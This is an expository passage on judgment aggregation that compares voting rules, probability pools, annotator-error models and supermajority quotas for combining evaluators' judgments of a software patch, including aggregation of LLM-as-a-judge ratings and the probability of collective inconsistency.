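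The two rules can differ when accepting one judgment forces several others. Under the ranked-agenda rule, the technicians would first agree that component 1 works, by eight votes to three. The majorities for components 2 and 3 are equally large, so either could come next. If the panel clears component 2 first, it has to blame component 3, which is also the distance-based rule's result. But if it clears component 3 first, it has to blame both 2 and 4, which overturns a larger total margin. The ranked-agenda rule doesn't take this difference into account when ordering the judgments.

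Another relative, the *Slater rule*, overturns as few majorities as possible and ignores their margins. It ties on all three patch panels because reversing any one majority makes the answers consistent. It therefore doesn't distinguish a patch that four of seven people reject from one that seven of nine reject.

Pettit's advice to follow past judgments becomes a voting rule if the panel fixes the order of the claims in advance. Under such a *sequential priority rule*, each of the patch panels must reject its majority verdict on whichever claim comes last, because the first two majority verdicts rule it out.

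| Order | Result on all three panels |
|---|---|
| P, Q, C or Q, P, C | 111: ready |
| P, C, Q or C, P, Q | 100: not ready, because it breaks something |
| Q, C, P or C, Q, P | 010: not ready, because the bug remains |

Premise-based voting is the sequential rule that puts the premises first. The ranked-agenda rule also takes claims one at a time, but in an order determined by the votes. A fixed order makes sense if the early judgments are more reliable, for instance because an automatic test has already settled P. Without such a reason, the order is arbitrary, and on the panel of nine it can overturn a seven-to-two vote.

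### How hard the calculation is

Endriss, Grandi and Porello proved that the distance-based rule can be much harder to compute than premise-based voting. The computation for premise-based voting grows only polynomially with the size of the problem when the agenda lists all the basic claims. Computing the distance-based rule requires a search among the consistent sets, whose number can double with each new premise.

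A single candidate is easy to check, so the question "is there a consistent set with at most *K* disagreements?" belongs to *NP*, the class of problems in which a computer can quickly verify a yes answer when given the right evidence. To find the smallest total, the computer can answer this question for different values of *K*, halving the remaining range each time. With nine evaluators and twenty claims, there can be at most 180 disagreements, so eight questions are enough. Θ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it is given answers to a logarithmic number of NP questions. Endriss, Grandi and Porello showed that the distance-based rule is complete for this class, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in it.

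Other rules are also hard to compute. Endriss, de Haan and colleagues examined eleven rules that work on any agenda and always give consistent results, and all eleven have complexity beyond NP. The Slater rule is in the same complexity class as the distance-based rule, and the ranked-agenda rule is in a higher one if nothing fixes the order of tied claims. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) proves that Kemeny's rule remains hard even for a panel of three, including when their rankings divide two to one on every pair of options.

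These results describe the worst case, and most rating forms are far from it. When a verdict joins its premises with "and", no search is necessary. If the majorities conflict, the developer compares two numbers, the margin against the verdict and the narrowest margin for any premise. A biography with thirty atomic claims has over a billion consistent sets of answers, but this comparison takes a moment. Where the logical links are more complicated, a computer can still try every combination of answers for about twenty independent premises, roughly a million sets.

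The number of possible answers grows faster with rankings. Ten AI outputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways and twenty in more than two quintillion, at which point a developer needs a specialised program. In *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* (2023), Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo adapted solvers that look for ways to make a logical formula true, and tested them on artificial data and a public library of preference data. Their method handled much larger problems than recent alternatives, and Conati and colleagues reported similar gains for a range of rules in 2024. Complexity is therefore a weak objection for a form with a few dozen questions and simple links, but it becomes a practical concern when a developer wants one consistent ranking of many outputs or one consistent record of hundreds of interlocking claims.

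### Ties on small panels

A more immediate problem is that the rule doesn't settle the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo, which ends in a tie. So does every other conflict between majorities for P, Q and not-C on a panel of three or five.

Each evaluator can agree with at most two of the three conflicting majorities. She therefore adds at most two votes to the sum of their margins and subtracts at least one, so the sum can't exceed the number of evaluators. On an odd-numbered panel, every margin is odd. For one margin to be smaller than both of the others, the three must be at least 1, 3 and 3, which requires at least seven evaluators.

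Some ties still settle the verdict. If one of five evaluators submits 111, two submit 100 and two submit 010, the closest sets are 100 and 010. Both say the patch isn't ready, and they differ only on what is wrong with it. But if two submit 111, two submit 100 and one submits 010, the closest sets are 111 and 100, and the verdict remains open.

A defender can reply that a tie is the right result when the votes favour no answer over the others. The developer can then ask more evaluators, which takes time, or decide in advance that ties count against the patch. A fixed tie-break takes no extra time, but it gives some answers priority, which the rule was meant to avoid, and on a panel of three it would decide every case where the majority verdicts contradict each other.

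### What counts as one disagreement

Results also depend on the measure of distance. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls it "highly arguable" whether the Hamming distance is the best choice. The *drastic distance*, for example, is 0 between identical sets and 1 between any others, so the panel adopts the most common form. Using it doesn't change the results for the three patch panels, but the technicians would blame components 2 and 4 instead of 3.

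A panel can also choose the answer that minimises the largest distance from any single evaluator. This is one way to pursue the aim of *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021), which argues that a group's answer should satisfy members equally and not be judged only by the will of the majority. The rule may be fair when friends choose a present together, but it works badly for questions of fact. Suppose 99 evaluators submit 111 and one submits 000. The set 111 is 3 away from the dissenter, while 100 and 010 are at most 2 away from anyone. The panel would report that the patch has exactly one fault, which nobody believes.

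A deeper problem is that the Hamming distance can count the same disagreement twice. Ben thinks the patch breaks something, so he also has to reject C, and the Hamming distance counts two disagreements between him and Ana although the second follows from the first. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) describes the *geodesic distance*, which avoids this. Two sets are neighbours if no other consistent set contains everything on which they agree, and the distance between any two sets is the smallest number of steps from neighbour to neighbour. On the patch agenda, each step changes one premise, and the verdict changes with it when necessary. The geodesic distance thus counts only disagreements about P and Q, and minimising its total amounts to premise-based voting. On the panel of nine, the totals become 7 for 111, 8 for 100, 10 for 010 and 11 for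 000, so the panel accepts a patch that seven of its members reject.

Measuring closeness to the votes therefore still requires choosing how much weight to give the premises and the verdict. The best reply is to make that choice openly and test how much the result depends on it. If a disagreement about C counts *w* times as much as one about a premise, setting *w* to 0 gives premise-based voting. With a very large *w*, the panel always keeps its majority verdict and gives up a premise. The seven evaluators accept the patch for any *w* below 3, and the nine reject it for any *w* above 1/5. Both results hold across a wide range of reasonable weights, so a developer can have some confidence in them without knowing the correct weight.

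Adding a redundant question changes the weights, even if nobody intends it. Questionnaires sometimes repeat a question in reversed wording to catch careless answers. Suppose the form also asks whether the developer should hold the patch back. Ana says no, and Ben and Cleo say yes. The totals become 6 for "ready", 5 for each set with one fault, and 6 for the set with both. The panel now rejects the patch, although the extra question adds no information. Endriss, Grandi and Porello use this effect in their proof. To represent a ranking of *m* options, they put *m*² + 1 copies of each logical rule for rankings on the agenda, so that any set of answers that breaks one of those rules is too far from the votes to be chosen.

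The developer can remove exact repetitions before counting. Near-repetitions are harder, because "breaks nothing else" and "passes all the existing tests" overlap without meaning the same thing. Explicit weights help here too, but someone has to choose them.

### An answer that nobody gave

When majorities conflict on P, Q and C, at least one evaluator has submitted the set that the distance-based rule selects, so that person can explain it. On larger agendas, the rule may select a set that no evaluator submitted. Suppose thirteen evaluators judge the patch with the documentation condition, R, included.

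| Number of evaluators | P: fixes the reported bug | Q: breaks nothing else | R: has adequate documentation | C: ready to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 8 to 5 | yes, 8 to 5 | yes, 7 to 6 | no, 8 to 5 |

The majority for R is the narrowest, so the panel overturns it and concludes that the patch isn't ready because its documentation is inadequate. But no evaluator thinks documentation is the only fault. Five found no fault, and the other eight found two each. All eight would still reject the patch if its author improved only the documentation.

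The panel can explain how it reached this answer, since it had to overrule one majority and R had the weakest support. This explains the votes but not the patch, which was Pettit's complaint about verdict-only voting. A defender of the rule can reply that the result still shows the developer where to check first, because the evaluators disagree most about R. If the developer only has to decide whether to merge, the imperfect reason may not matter. If the patch's author wants to know what to fix, the eight objectors' forms will help her more than the panel's answer.

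## The case for not forcing a yes or no on every point

The distance-based rule marks the documentation as faulty in that last case because it has to return a yes or no on all four claims. The votes give good reason to think the patch has some fault, but little reason to single one out. Pivato argues that a group rarely needs a definite answer to every question. A panel that accepts this can report probabilities, use the pattern of votes to estimate what is true, or give no verdict on claims with too little support.

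### Averaging probabilities

Suppose the form asks Ana, Ben and Cleo how likely each claim is to be true. The simplest way to combine their answers is a weighted average, which statisticians call the *linear pool*. If *μ*ⱼ(A) is evaluator *j*'s probability for a claim A, and the weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1, the panel's probability is:

*μ*(A) = *w*₁*μ*₁(A) + … + *w*ₙ*μ*ₙ(A)

The weights can be equal or reflect each person's confidence, as in some experiments on AI debate. If all three evaluators are certain of their answers, their probabilities are all 1 or 0. With equal weights, the panel then gives P a probability of two thirds, Q two thirds and C one third.

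These numbers are consistent with each other. Together, they mean the panel gives a one-third chance to each of three outcomes: the patch has no fault, it breaks something, or it leaves the bug in place. Averages of coherent probabilities are always coherent, because the laws of probability require certain sums to hold and averaging preserves sums. The averages also keep information that the majority votes lose, namely that the panel's doubt is evenly divided between two faults and that nobody expects both.

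### A lottery with three tickets

The contradiction returns when the panel turns the averages back into yes-or-no answers. If it accepts every claim with an average probability above one half, it again accepts P, Q and not-C.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the same difficulty for a single person in 1961. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but everyone knows that one will. Philosophers call this the *lottery paradox*.

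Douven and Romeijn (2007), in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, showed that the two problems share a structure. They treat each voter as a possible state of the world in which exactly the claims that voter accepts are true. The share of voters who accept a claim then serves as its probability. The patch table becomes a lottery with three tickets, won by whoever is right about the patch. P is true if Ana or Ben is right, so accepting P means believing that Cleo's ticket loses. Accepting Q means believing that Ben's loses, and accepting not-C means believing that Ana's does. Each of these beliefs has a two-thirds chance of being true, but they can't all be true because one ticket has to win.

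Some philosophers respond to the lottery paradox by denying that a person who accepts two claims must also accept their conjunction. A panel that took this view would publish P, Q and "not ready" with a warning not to combine them. This may be enough for a reader who needs only one of the answers, but anyone who reasons from all three will reach a contradiction.

Another response is to accept a probable claim unless a special condition defeats it, such as a conflict with other probable claims. This would violate independence, which many people think a panel should give up anyway. But Douven and Romeijn prove that no such condition helps if it is purely formal, meaning that it depends only on logic and the numbers and treats all evaluators and all claims alike.

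The proof works by swapping evaluators. Suppose the agenda contains every claim that someone could build from P and Q, and the rule accepts P, which Cleo rejects. Swapping Cleo with Ana turns the supporters of P (Ana and Ben) into the supporters of not-C (Cleo and Ben). Swapping Cleo with Ben instead turns the supporters of P into the supporters of Q (Ana and Cleo). A purely formal rule must treat these pairs alike, so it must accept Q and not-C as well. If the panel must also accept the conjunction of any claims it accepts, it will accept a contradiction. To avoid this, a formal rule must not accept any claim that even one evaluator rejects.

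The theorem covers many rules that List and Pettit's doesn't, but it assumes a richer agenda and a profile in which no two evaluators agree on everything. It also does not exclude rules that treat some claims as special because of their content, such as premise-based voting, where someone has marked P and Q as premises.

A panel could also update its probabilities each time it accepts a claim, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested for lottery tickets. If the panel accepts P first, it rules out Cleo's view and gives Ana's and Ben's a probability of one half each. Q and C then each have a probability of one half, so the panel takes no position on either. If it accepts not-C first, it takes no position on P or Q. Updating prevents the contradiction, but the result depends on the order of the questions, as it does under a sequential priority rule.

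Pivato proves that no method of turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers works on every agenda, even if each claim has its own threshold. He requires only that the method answer every question, accept every claim with probability 1, and never produce a contradiction. If such a method existed, a panel could apply it to vote shares, treating 60 percent support as a probability of 0.6. The panel would then have an aggregation rule that settles each claim separately, treats evaluators equally, preserves unanimity and is always consistent, but no such rule exists on agendas that allow only dictatorships.

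The patch agenda is simple enough to allow such a rule. The panel can accept each of P, Q and C if its probability is exactly 1, and its negation otherwise. This is the unanimity rule again, under which any doubt counts as a no.

### Averages and geometric pools

Even without rounding, averages can misrepresent what evaluators think. In the earlier example, one evaluator gave P and Q a probability of 0.9 each, and another gave them 0.1 each. Averaging their judgments made independent premises look connected.

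The *geometric pool* avoids this by multiplying the evaluators' probabilities, whereas the linear pool adds them. For each combination of answers on P and Q, the developer takes the *n*th root of the product of the *n* evaluators' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Combination | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
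| P and Q | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| P but not Q | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Q but not P | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The difference matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test proves that the patch fixes the bug. If the developer averaged the probabilities before the test, the panel's probability for Q rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. If the evaluators see the test result before the developer averages, the average for Q stays at 0.5, because both evaluators consider Q unrelated to P and don't change their probabilities for it. The geometric pool gives 0.5 in both cases.

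The jump to 0.82 may be justified. The test supports the optimistic evaluator, and if she is the better judge of code, the developer has some reason to trust her about Q too. A linear pool suits a developer who thinks one evaluator is right but doesn't know which, while a geometric pool suits one who thinks the evaluators each have part of the evidence and are right about how the claims are related.

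Geometric pools also have defects. They give a combination zero probability if any evaluator does, whatever the others think. This is right if that evaluator has proof, but dangerous if she is merely overconfident. When Ana, Ben and Cleo are all certain, every combination gets zero from someone, so the pool is undefined. If they each instead give their own set of answers a probability of 0.94 and the other three sets 0.02 each, the geometric pool is about 0.61 for P, 0.61 for Q and 0.31 for C. A threshold of one half would then accept P and Q but reject C, which is the same contradiction.

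The geometric pool also fails to preserve independence on longer forms. Suppose two evaluators agree that P and Q are independent and have a probability of 0.5 each. They also agree on how likely the patch is to have adequate documentation (R), except when P and Q are both true, where one gives R a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the developer pools all eight combinations of P, Q and R, the probability of C falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, and P and Q each fall to about 0.44. The disagreement about documentation changes the pooled probabilities for the code, even though the evaluators agreed on those.

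Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, according to results that Pivato collects from the statistical literature. If the panel's probability for each claim depends only on the evaluators' probabilities for that claim, and is zero whenever theirs are all zero, the rule must be a linear pool. A linear pool can't always preserve independence unless it copies one person. Other theorems extend this result to a broad family of rules. Pivato calls these results probabilistic versions of List and Pettit's theorem, and concludes that a panel can't rationally build its probabilities from its members' probabilities alone, because it also needs to know what information those probabilities are based on.

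Evaluators don't always have to share everything they know. If several people have taken independent measurements of the same quantity with the same precision, Pivato shows that it is enough for each to report an average and the number of measurements behind it. An evaluator could similarly state how many tests she ran. Where people can report only probabilities, a formula can combine them, provided that the panel starts from a shared prior probability *μ*(A) and its members' information is suitably independent:

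*μ*(A, given everyone's information) = *μ*₁(A) × … × *μ*ₙ(A) ÷ *μ*(A)ⁿ⁻¹

In Pivato's example, one juror knows that a point lies in the west half of a square, and another knows that it lies in the south half. Each gives the south-west quarter a probability of ½. The prior probability is ¼, so the formula gives (½ × ½) ÷ ¼ = 1, which is correct. But if the question is whether the point lies in either the south-west or the north-east quarter, the prior is ½ and each juror again gives a probability of ½. The formula then gives (½ × ½) ÷ ½ = ½, although the jurors together know that the answer is yes. Correcting this result requires a factor of 2, which the panel can calculate only if it knows how the jurors' information is related.

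Discussion can reveal information that the formula misses. When the second juror announces "one half" for the south-west quarter, the first realises that the point must be in the south, because otherwise the second would have said zero. Both then become certain. In the two-quarter version, the jurors learn nothing from the announcements and stay at one half unless they explain their reasons. Pivato takes this as an argument for letting people deliberate before anyone pools their answers, though he notes that real people often still disagree after long discussions.

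### Estimating the truth from the votes

A developer who has only yes-or-no votes can still estimate how likely each claim is to be true if the same people have judged many items. The best-known method is a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has an unobserved true label, and that each evaluator has one fixed rate of saying yes when the true label is yes and another when it is no. It also assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one evaluator's vote gives no information about another's.

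Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have judged whether each of 200 patches is ready. The developer first gives each patch a provisional probability of being ready, such as its share of yes votes, which is one third for the patch in the opening example. The developer then uses these probabilities to estimate each evaluator's two rates, counting that patch as one third ready and two thirds not ready. With the estimated rates, Bayes' rule gives a new probability for every patch. The developer repeats both steps, starting from the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure *expectation-maximisation*.

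In effect, the result is a weighted vote, in which an evaluator's weight depends on how well her votes separate ready patches from unready ones. Suppose half of all patches are ready, Ana judges 90 percent of them correctly, and Ben and Cleo each judge 60 percent correctly. Ana says the patch is ready, and Ben and Cleo say it isn't. The odds that it is ready are:

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4 : 1

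The model gives the patch an 80 percent chance of being ready, although two of three people voted no. Weighting the evaluators unequally gives up anonymity, but their records justify it. The method can't work with a panel that meets only once. It also requires assuming that most evaluators do better than chance, because the same votes could come from a panel that is usually right or, if the true labels were reversed, from one that is usually wrong.

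### Judges who share mistakes

The assumption of conditional independence is often false. If Ben and Cleo were two copies of the same AI system, their two no votes would count as one, and the odds in the example would be 6 to 1 in favour of "ready", not 4 to 1. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study this problem for language models that judge other models' outputs. Such judges often share training data, architectures and prompts, so they tend to make mistakes on the same items.

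They replace conditional independence with an *Ising model*, which physicists devised to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align. If *J*ⱼ is 1 when judge *j* votes yes and 0 otherwise, and *y* is the true label, the probability of a set of votes *J* is proportional to:

exp( Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ )

The number *h*ⱼ expresses judge *j*'s own tendency to vote yes, and *W*ⱼₖ expresses how strongly judges *j* and *k* tend to vote yes together. Both can depend on *y*. If every *W*ⱼₖ is zero, the judges are conditionally independent. If the *W*ⱼₖ are the same for true and false claims, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the correct weights differ from those estimated with a model that omits the *W* terms. If the *W*ⱼₖ differ between true and false claims, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree, because their agreement is evidence of whether the claim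 is true.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring this evidence can cause errors that adding more judges won't remove. Suppose, as an illustration that meets the conditions of their theorem, that 40 percent of a large panel says yes to any patch that isn't ready. When a patch is ready, 90 percent says yes in seven cases out of ten, but in the other three a shared mistake leaves only 10 percent saying yes. Each judge is better than chance, with 66 percent accuracy on ready patches and 60 percent on the others. A model that assumes independence treats a 10 percent yes vote as overwhelming evidence that the patch isn't ready, so it misjudges three tenths of all ready patches, however large the panel. A model that includes the dependence gets these cases right, because patches that aren't ready never get so few yes votes.

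The researchers tested their method on three tasks in which ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, rated relevance, toxicity and summaries. It did better than the classical methods. *From Many Voices to One* takes a similar approach, with a model that separates an output's quality from features, such as length, that sway many judges at once. This reduced aggregation error by up to 25 percent.

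Both results concern AI judges, which can all rate the same thousands of items. People also share mistakes, which limits how much a larger panel helps, but a developer would find the pattern of shared mistakes harder to measure in people. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so a full Ising model has 90 values of *W* to estimate, 45 for true claims and 45 for false ones. If each human rater sees only a few dozen outputs, most pairs of raters will have seen almost none of the same ones.

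### Fitting a model to each claim separately

These methods estimate each label separately, without connecting the label for C to the labels for P and Q. A developer who applies them to each question on the form can therefore bring back a worse version of the discursive dilemma.

Suppose each evaluator is right 80 percent of the time on every claim, and the developer starts from even odds on each. P and Q each get two yes votes and one no vote, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. C, the claim that both are true, gets one yes vote and two no votes, which gives it a probability of 20 percent. But if P and Q are each 80 percent likely, the probability that both are true must be at least 60 percent. Averages never contradict each other, and majority votes do so only as yes-or-no answers, but these estimates are incoherent even as probabilities.

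The remedy is to treat the correct set of answers as a single unknown with four possible values: the patch has no fault, only breaks something, only leaves the bug, or does both. Any probability distribution over these values is coherent. The developer must then choose a model of how evaluators make mistakes, and that choice can determine the verdict.

Suppose first that evaluators judge P and Q separately, are right 80 percent of the time on each, and derive C from their answers. If the four combinations of true and false for P and Q are equally likely initially, P and Q are each 80 percent likely to be true after the verdicts and C is 64 percent likely, so the patch is probably ready. Now suppose instead that each evaluator has a 70 percent chance of understanding the patch and filling in the whole form correctly, and a 10 percent chance of misreading it and submitting each of the three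 wrong forms. P and Q are then each 64 percent likely to be true, but C is only 32 percent likely.

Whether to trust the premises or the verdict now depends on how people make mistakes, which is an improvement because evidence can answer that question. A developer who later learns which past patches worked can check whether evaluators who were wrong about one premise were also more likely to be wrong about the other.

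### Requiring more than a majority

A panel that wants plain yes-or-no judgments can raise the number of votes it requires and make no judgment on claims that fall short. On the agenda of P, Q and C, a quota of more than two thirds rules out contradictions. The only set of conflicting claims that a majority vote can produce is {P, Q, not-C}. If the panel accepted all three, fewer than a third of the evaluators would reject each claim. Even if no evaluator rejected more than one, those rejecting a claim would make up less than the whole panel. At least one evaluator would therefore have to accept P, Q and not-C, which is impossible because each evaluator is consistent.

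A quota of exactly two thirds would fail, since Ana, Ben and Cleo give each of the three claims exactly that much support. For other agendas, let *k* be the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. By the same argument, the claims a panel accepts will be consistent if it accepts a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do. The patch with a documentation requirement has *k* = 4 and needs more than three quarters. A biography with thirty atomic claims, plus the claim that all of them are true, has *k* = 31 and needs more than 30/31, which means unanimity on any panel of 31 people or fewer.

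Requiring more than two-thirds agreement often leaves a panel with no verdict, even on a simple question. Ana, Ben and Cleo would report nothing about the patch. The thirteen evaluators who also judged its documentation would report nothing either, since no claim or negation has more than eight votes. A panel of three can meet the threshold only by being unanimous. If each member is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will all agree on a given claim only 52 percent of the time. When they do agree, they are wrong about 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent for majority voting. That may be a good tradeoff for a safety audit that can send unresolved claims to a laboratory, but a poor one for a developer with a thousand patches to process.

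A quota also doesn't guarantee that the panel accepts what follows from its own judgments. If two of four evaluators accept P, Q and C, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q, then each premise has three quarters of the votes and C has half. The panel accepts both premises but reaches no judgment on the verdict, C. It can add C without contradicting itself, because adding the consequences of a consistent set keeps it consistent. But then it calls a patch ready when only half its members voted for that verdict.

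If a panel votes on each claim separately and treats its members equally, it can always accept what follows from its judgments only by requiring unanimity to accept a claim, which gives every member a veto. The earlier argument about oligarchies applies here too.

Instead of staying silent, the panel can publish its vote counts, which here are two to one for P, two to one for Q, and two to one against C. These counts show the disagreement, but readers shouldn't treat them as probabilities. If P is as likely to be true as false before the vote, and three evaluators are each right 80 percent of the time with independent errors, then a two-to-one vote for P makes its probability 80 percent, not 67.

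### Questions with more than one defensible answer

A vote of two to one can also mean that the question was unclear. If a patch slows the program slightly, an evaluator asked whether it "breaks nothing else" might find both yes and no reasonable but must choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how such forced choices affect the testing of AI judges. Developers usually test an AI judge by collecting several human ratings of each output, reducing them to one "gold" label, and counting how often the judge agrees with it.

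Guerdan and colleagues compare a forced choice with a *response set*, in which a rater ticks every answer she finds reasonable. The forced choice loses information that no later calculation can recover. Suppose 60 percent of raters choose yes and 40 percent choose no. They might each accept only the answer they chose, or they might all find both answers reasonable. The raters really disagree only in the first case.

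Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the researchers found that choosing an AI judge by the usual tests could give one that performed up to 31 percent worse than the judge chosen by their own method. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the design with eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tasks covered properties such as relevance, fluency and factual consistency, and each item had at least three human ratings. The researchers asked every model for both a forced choice and a response set, ten times per item. They then picked the best judge by various measures of agreement and checked how well it did at two practical jobs, filtering out bad content and estimating how common it is.

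The models differed greatly in how they handled unclear cases. When they rated a summary as not fluent, some would also have accepted "fluent" as an answer only 10 percent of the time, and others 53 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one standard measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing the wrong judge added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

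The human side of the experiment is weaker because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to simulate the response sets people would have given, varying the share who would have accepted both answers across the range they found in the models. When that share was low, comparing the full distribution of human answers with the model's worked almost as well as using response sets. The gap became substantial once roughly 20 to 30 percent of the people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The experiment doesn't show how often this is true of human raters, and the models it tested are now old. But Guerdan and colleagues found that just 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to correct most of the problem, and they recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option wherever possible.

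When a panel judges a compound claim, such an option separates conflicts caused by an unclear guideline from conflicts between confident judgments. If Ben ticks both answers on Q because he can't tell whether a slower program counts as a broken one, the developer should clarify the guideline and ask again. If he ticks only no because he saw a feature fail, the option changes nothing. Ana, Ben and Cleo agree on what the claims mean and are sure of their answers, so each would tick only the answer they voted for, and the majorities would still conflict.

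### A single training signal

The obvious objection is that training needs one signal. A developer can't reward an AI system with a distribution of opinions, and a patch either goes into the code or doesn't.

A single training signal doesn't have to be a yes or a no. Kenton and colleagues used the share of an AI judge's decisions as the reward in their debates, and a model that learns to predict human verdicts can use shares too. Developers commonly train such a model by minimising −*s* ln *q* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *q*), where *s* is the target and *q* is the model's prediction. This expression is smallest when *q* equals *s*. If one third of the panel calls a patch ready, the model learns to predict one third, whereas a majority label would teach it to treat the patch like one that everybody rejected. Using shares also avoids training the model on a patch that is labelled as meeting both conditions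 for readiness but also as "not ready". The targets are instead two thirds for each condition and one third for readiness, which could all be correct together.

A developer who uses fractions still has to choose how to calculate them. The reward for the system that argued for merging would be 1/3 if they use the share of votes for C, 4/9 if they multiply the shares for P and Q, and 0.64 under the model in which evaluators judge each premise separately with 80 percent accuracy. These numbers differ less than 0 and 1 do, so choosing the wrong method distorts training less than it would with yes-or-no verdicts.

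Decisions about a patch don't require a verdict on every claim either. Pivato points out that a group usually has to choose an action, and that the standard way to choose under uncertainty is to pick the action with the best expected result. Suppose merging a good patch brings a benefit *b*, merging a bad one does harm *h*, and the patch is ready with probability *p*. The developer should then merge it when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*. If *p* is one third, the benefit must be more than twice the harm.

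The same probabilities can guide several decisions. In the earlier example, the panel's separate votes led the developer to close the bug report and keep the patch out of the code. Someone comparing whole plans would never choose this combination, because the bug stays in the program whether or not the patch would have fixed it. The developer should decide how much each benefit and harm matters, and ask the evaluators only about the facts. According to a theorem that Pivato cites, a panel that pools its members' values along with their probabilities can choose an option that every member expects to turn out worse than some alternative.

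This approach is least convincing where rules attach consequences to findings of fact. A court has to decide whether there was a contract, and an auditor may have to decide whether a system met a safety requirement. Pivato regards such rules as shorthand for reasoning about consequences, and would set them aside when they lead to a discursive dilemma. An auditor usually lacks the authority to do that, but she can use a quota and record "no finding" on the claims that fall short, as long as the rules assign the burden of proof. If Ana, Ben and Cleo make no finding on whether the patch is ready, it is rejected when the developer has to show that it is ready and accepted when a critic has to show that it isn't.

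## How often contradictions arise and which method is more accurate

On a panel with an odd number of members, verdict-only voting and premise-based voting give different verdicts on the patch only when the majorities on P, Q and C contradict one another. If that rarely happens, a developer can use whichever method is cheaper, but if it happens often, the developer needs to know which is more likely to be right.

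### Contradictions by chance

In the working paper *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, later published as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, List (2002) calculated how often to expect a contradiction. Each evaluator can submit one of four consistent forms, so three evaluators can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. The majorities conflict only if one evaluator accepts both premises, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. The three evaluators can fill those roles in six ways. If every form is equally likely and the evaluators work independently, the panel contradicts itself with probability 6/64, or about 9 percent.

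The probability of a contradiction rises to 22 percent for eleven evaluators and approaches one quarter for very large panels. About a quarter of a large panel accepts C, so a majority almost certainly rejects it. The majority verdicts on P and Q are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no, so both are yes a quarter of the time.

People who have read the same code don't fill in their forms at random, and List found that small departures from equal chances greatly change how often contradictions arise.

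| Chance that an evaluator accepts both premises, only P, only Q, neither | 3 evaluators | 11 evaluators | 101 evaluators | 1,001 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26%, 25%, 25%, 24% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 54% |
| 49%, 20%, 20%, 11% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 74% |
| 51%, 20%, 20%, 9% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% |

As a panel grows, the share of evaluators who accept a proposition settles close to each evaluator's chance of accepting it. A contradiction therefore becomes almost certain if each evaluator is more likely than not to accept P, and likewise Q, but less likely than not to accept both. Raising the chance of accepting both from 49 to 51 percent barely changes the probability of a contradiction on a panel of eleven, but on a very large panel it makes a contradiction almost impossible instead of almost certain.

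### Contradictions among competent evaluators

Suppose each evaluator judges each premise correctly with probability *p*, her *competence*, and errors are independent across premises and evaluators. If the patch is ready, she accepts C only when she is right about both premises, which has probability *p*². With *p* = 0.6, each premise gets 60 percent of the votes on average, and C gets only 36 percent. The panel then contradicts itself 12 percent of the time with three members, 40 percent with eleven and about 96 percent with 101.

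The same thing happens at any competence between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.707), because *p*² is then below one half. Above 0.707, C also tends to win a majority, and contradictions disappear as the panel grows. If evaluators find one premise easier than the other, contradictions disappear when the product of the two competences is above one half. For example, a good automatic test might let evaluators judge P with 95 percent accuracy, but Q with only 60 percent. The product is 0.57, so a large panel would rarely contradict itself.

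When at least one premise is false, contradictions become rare in large panels at any competence above one half, because the majority is very likely to reject the false premise. So if a panel of 101 people with competence 0.6 produces a contradiction, that is strong evidence that the patch is ready, even though most of them say it isn't.

The results are reversed when a verdict needs only one true premise. Suppose that in Kornhauser and Sager's example of an appeal over a coerced confession and an improperly chosen jury, neither complaint is sound and each judge has a 60 percent chance of dismissing each one. On average, only 36 percent of judges would dismiss both, so a large court would usually reject each complaint but still vote for a new trial.

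With rankings, by contrast, the chance of a Condorcet cycle falls towards zero as the number of voters grows, if each voter is at least slightly more likely to rank the correct option first than any other option. This result assumes List's model of how voters rank the remaining options. A developer can therefore make cycles less likely by adding modestly competent evaluators, but adding the same people to the patch panel can make a contradiction more likely.

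### Long answers

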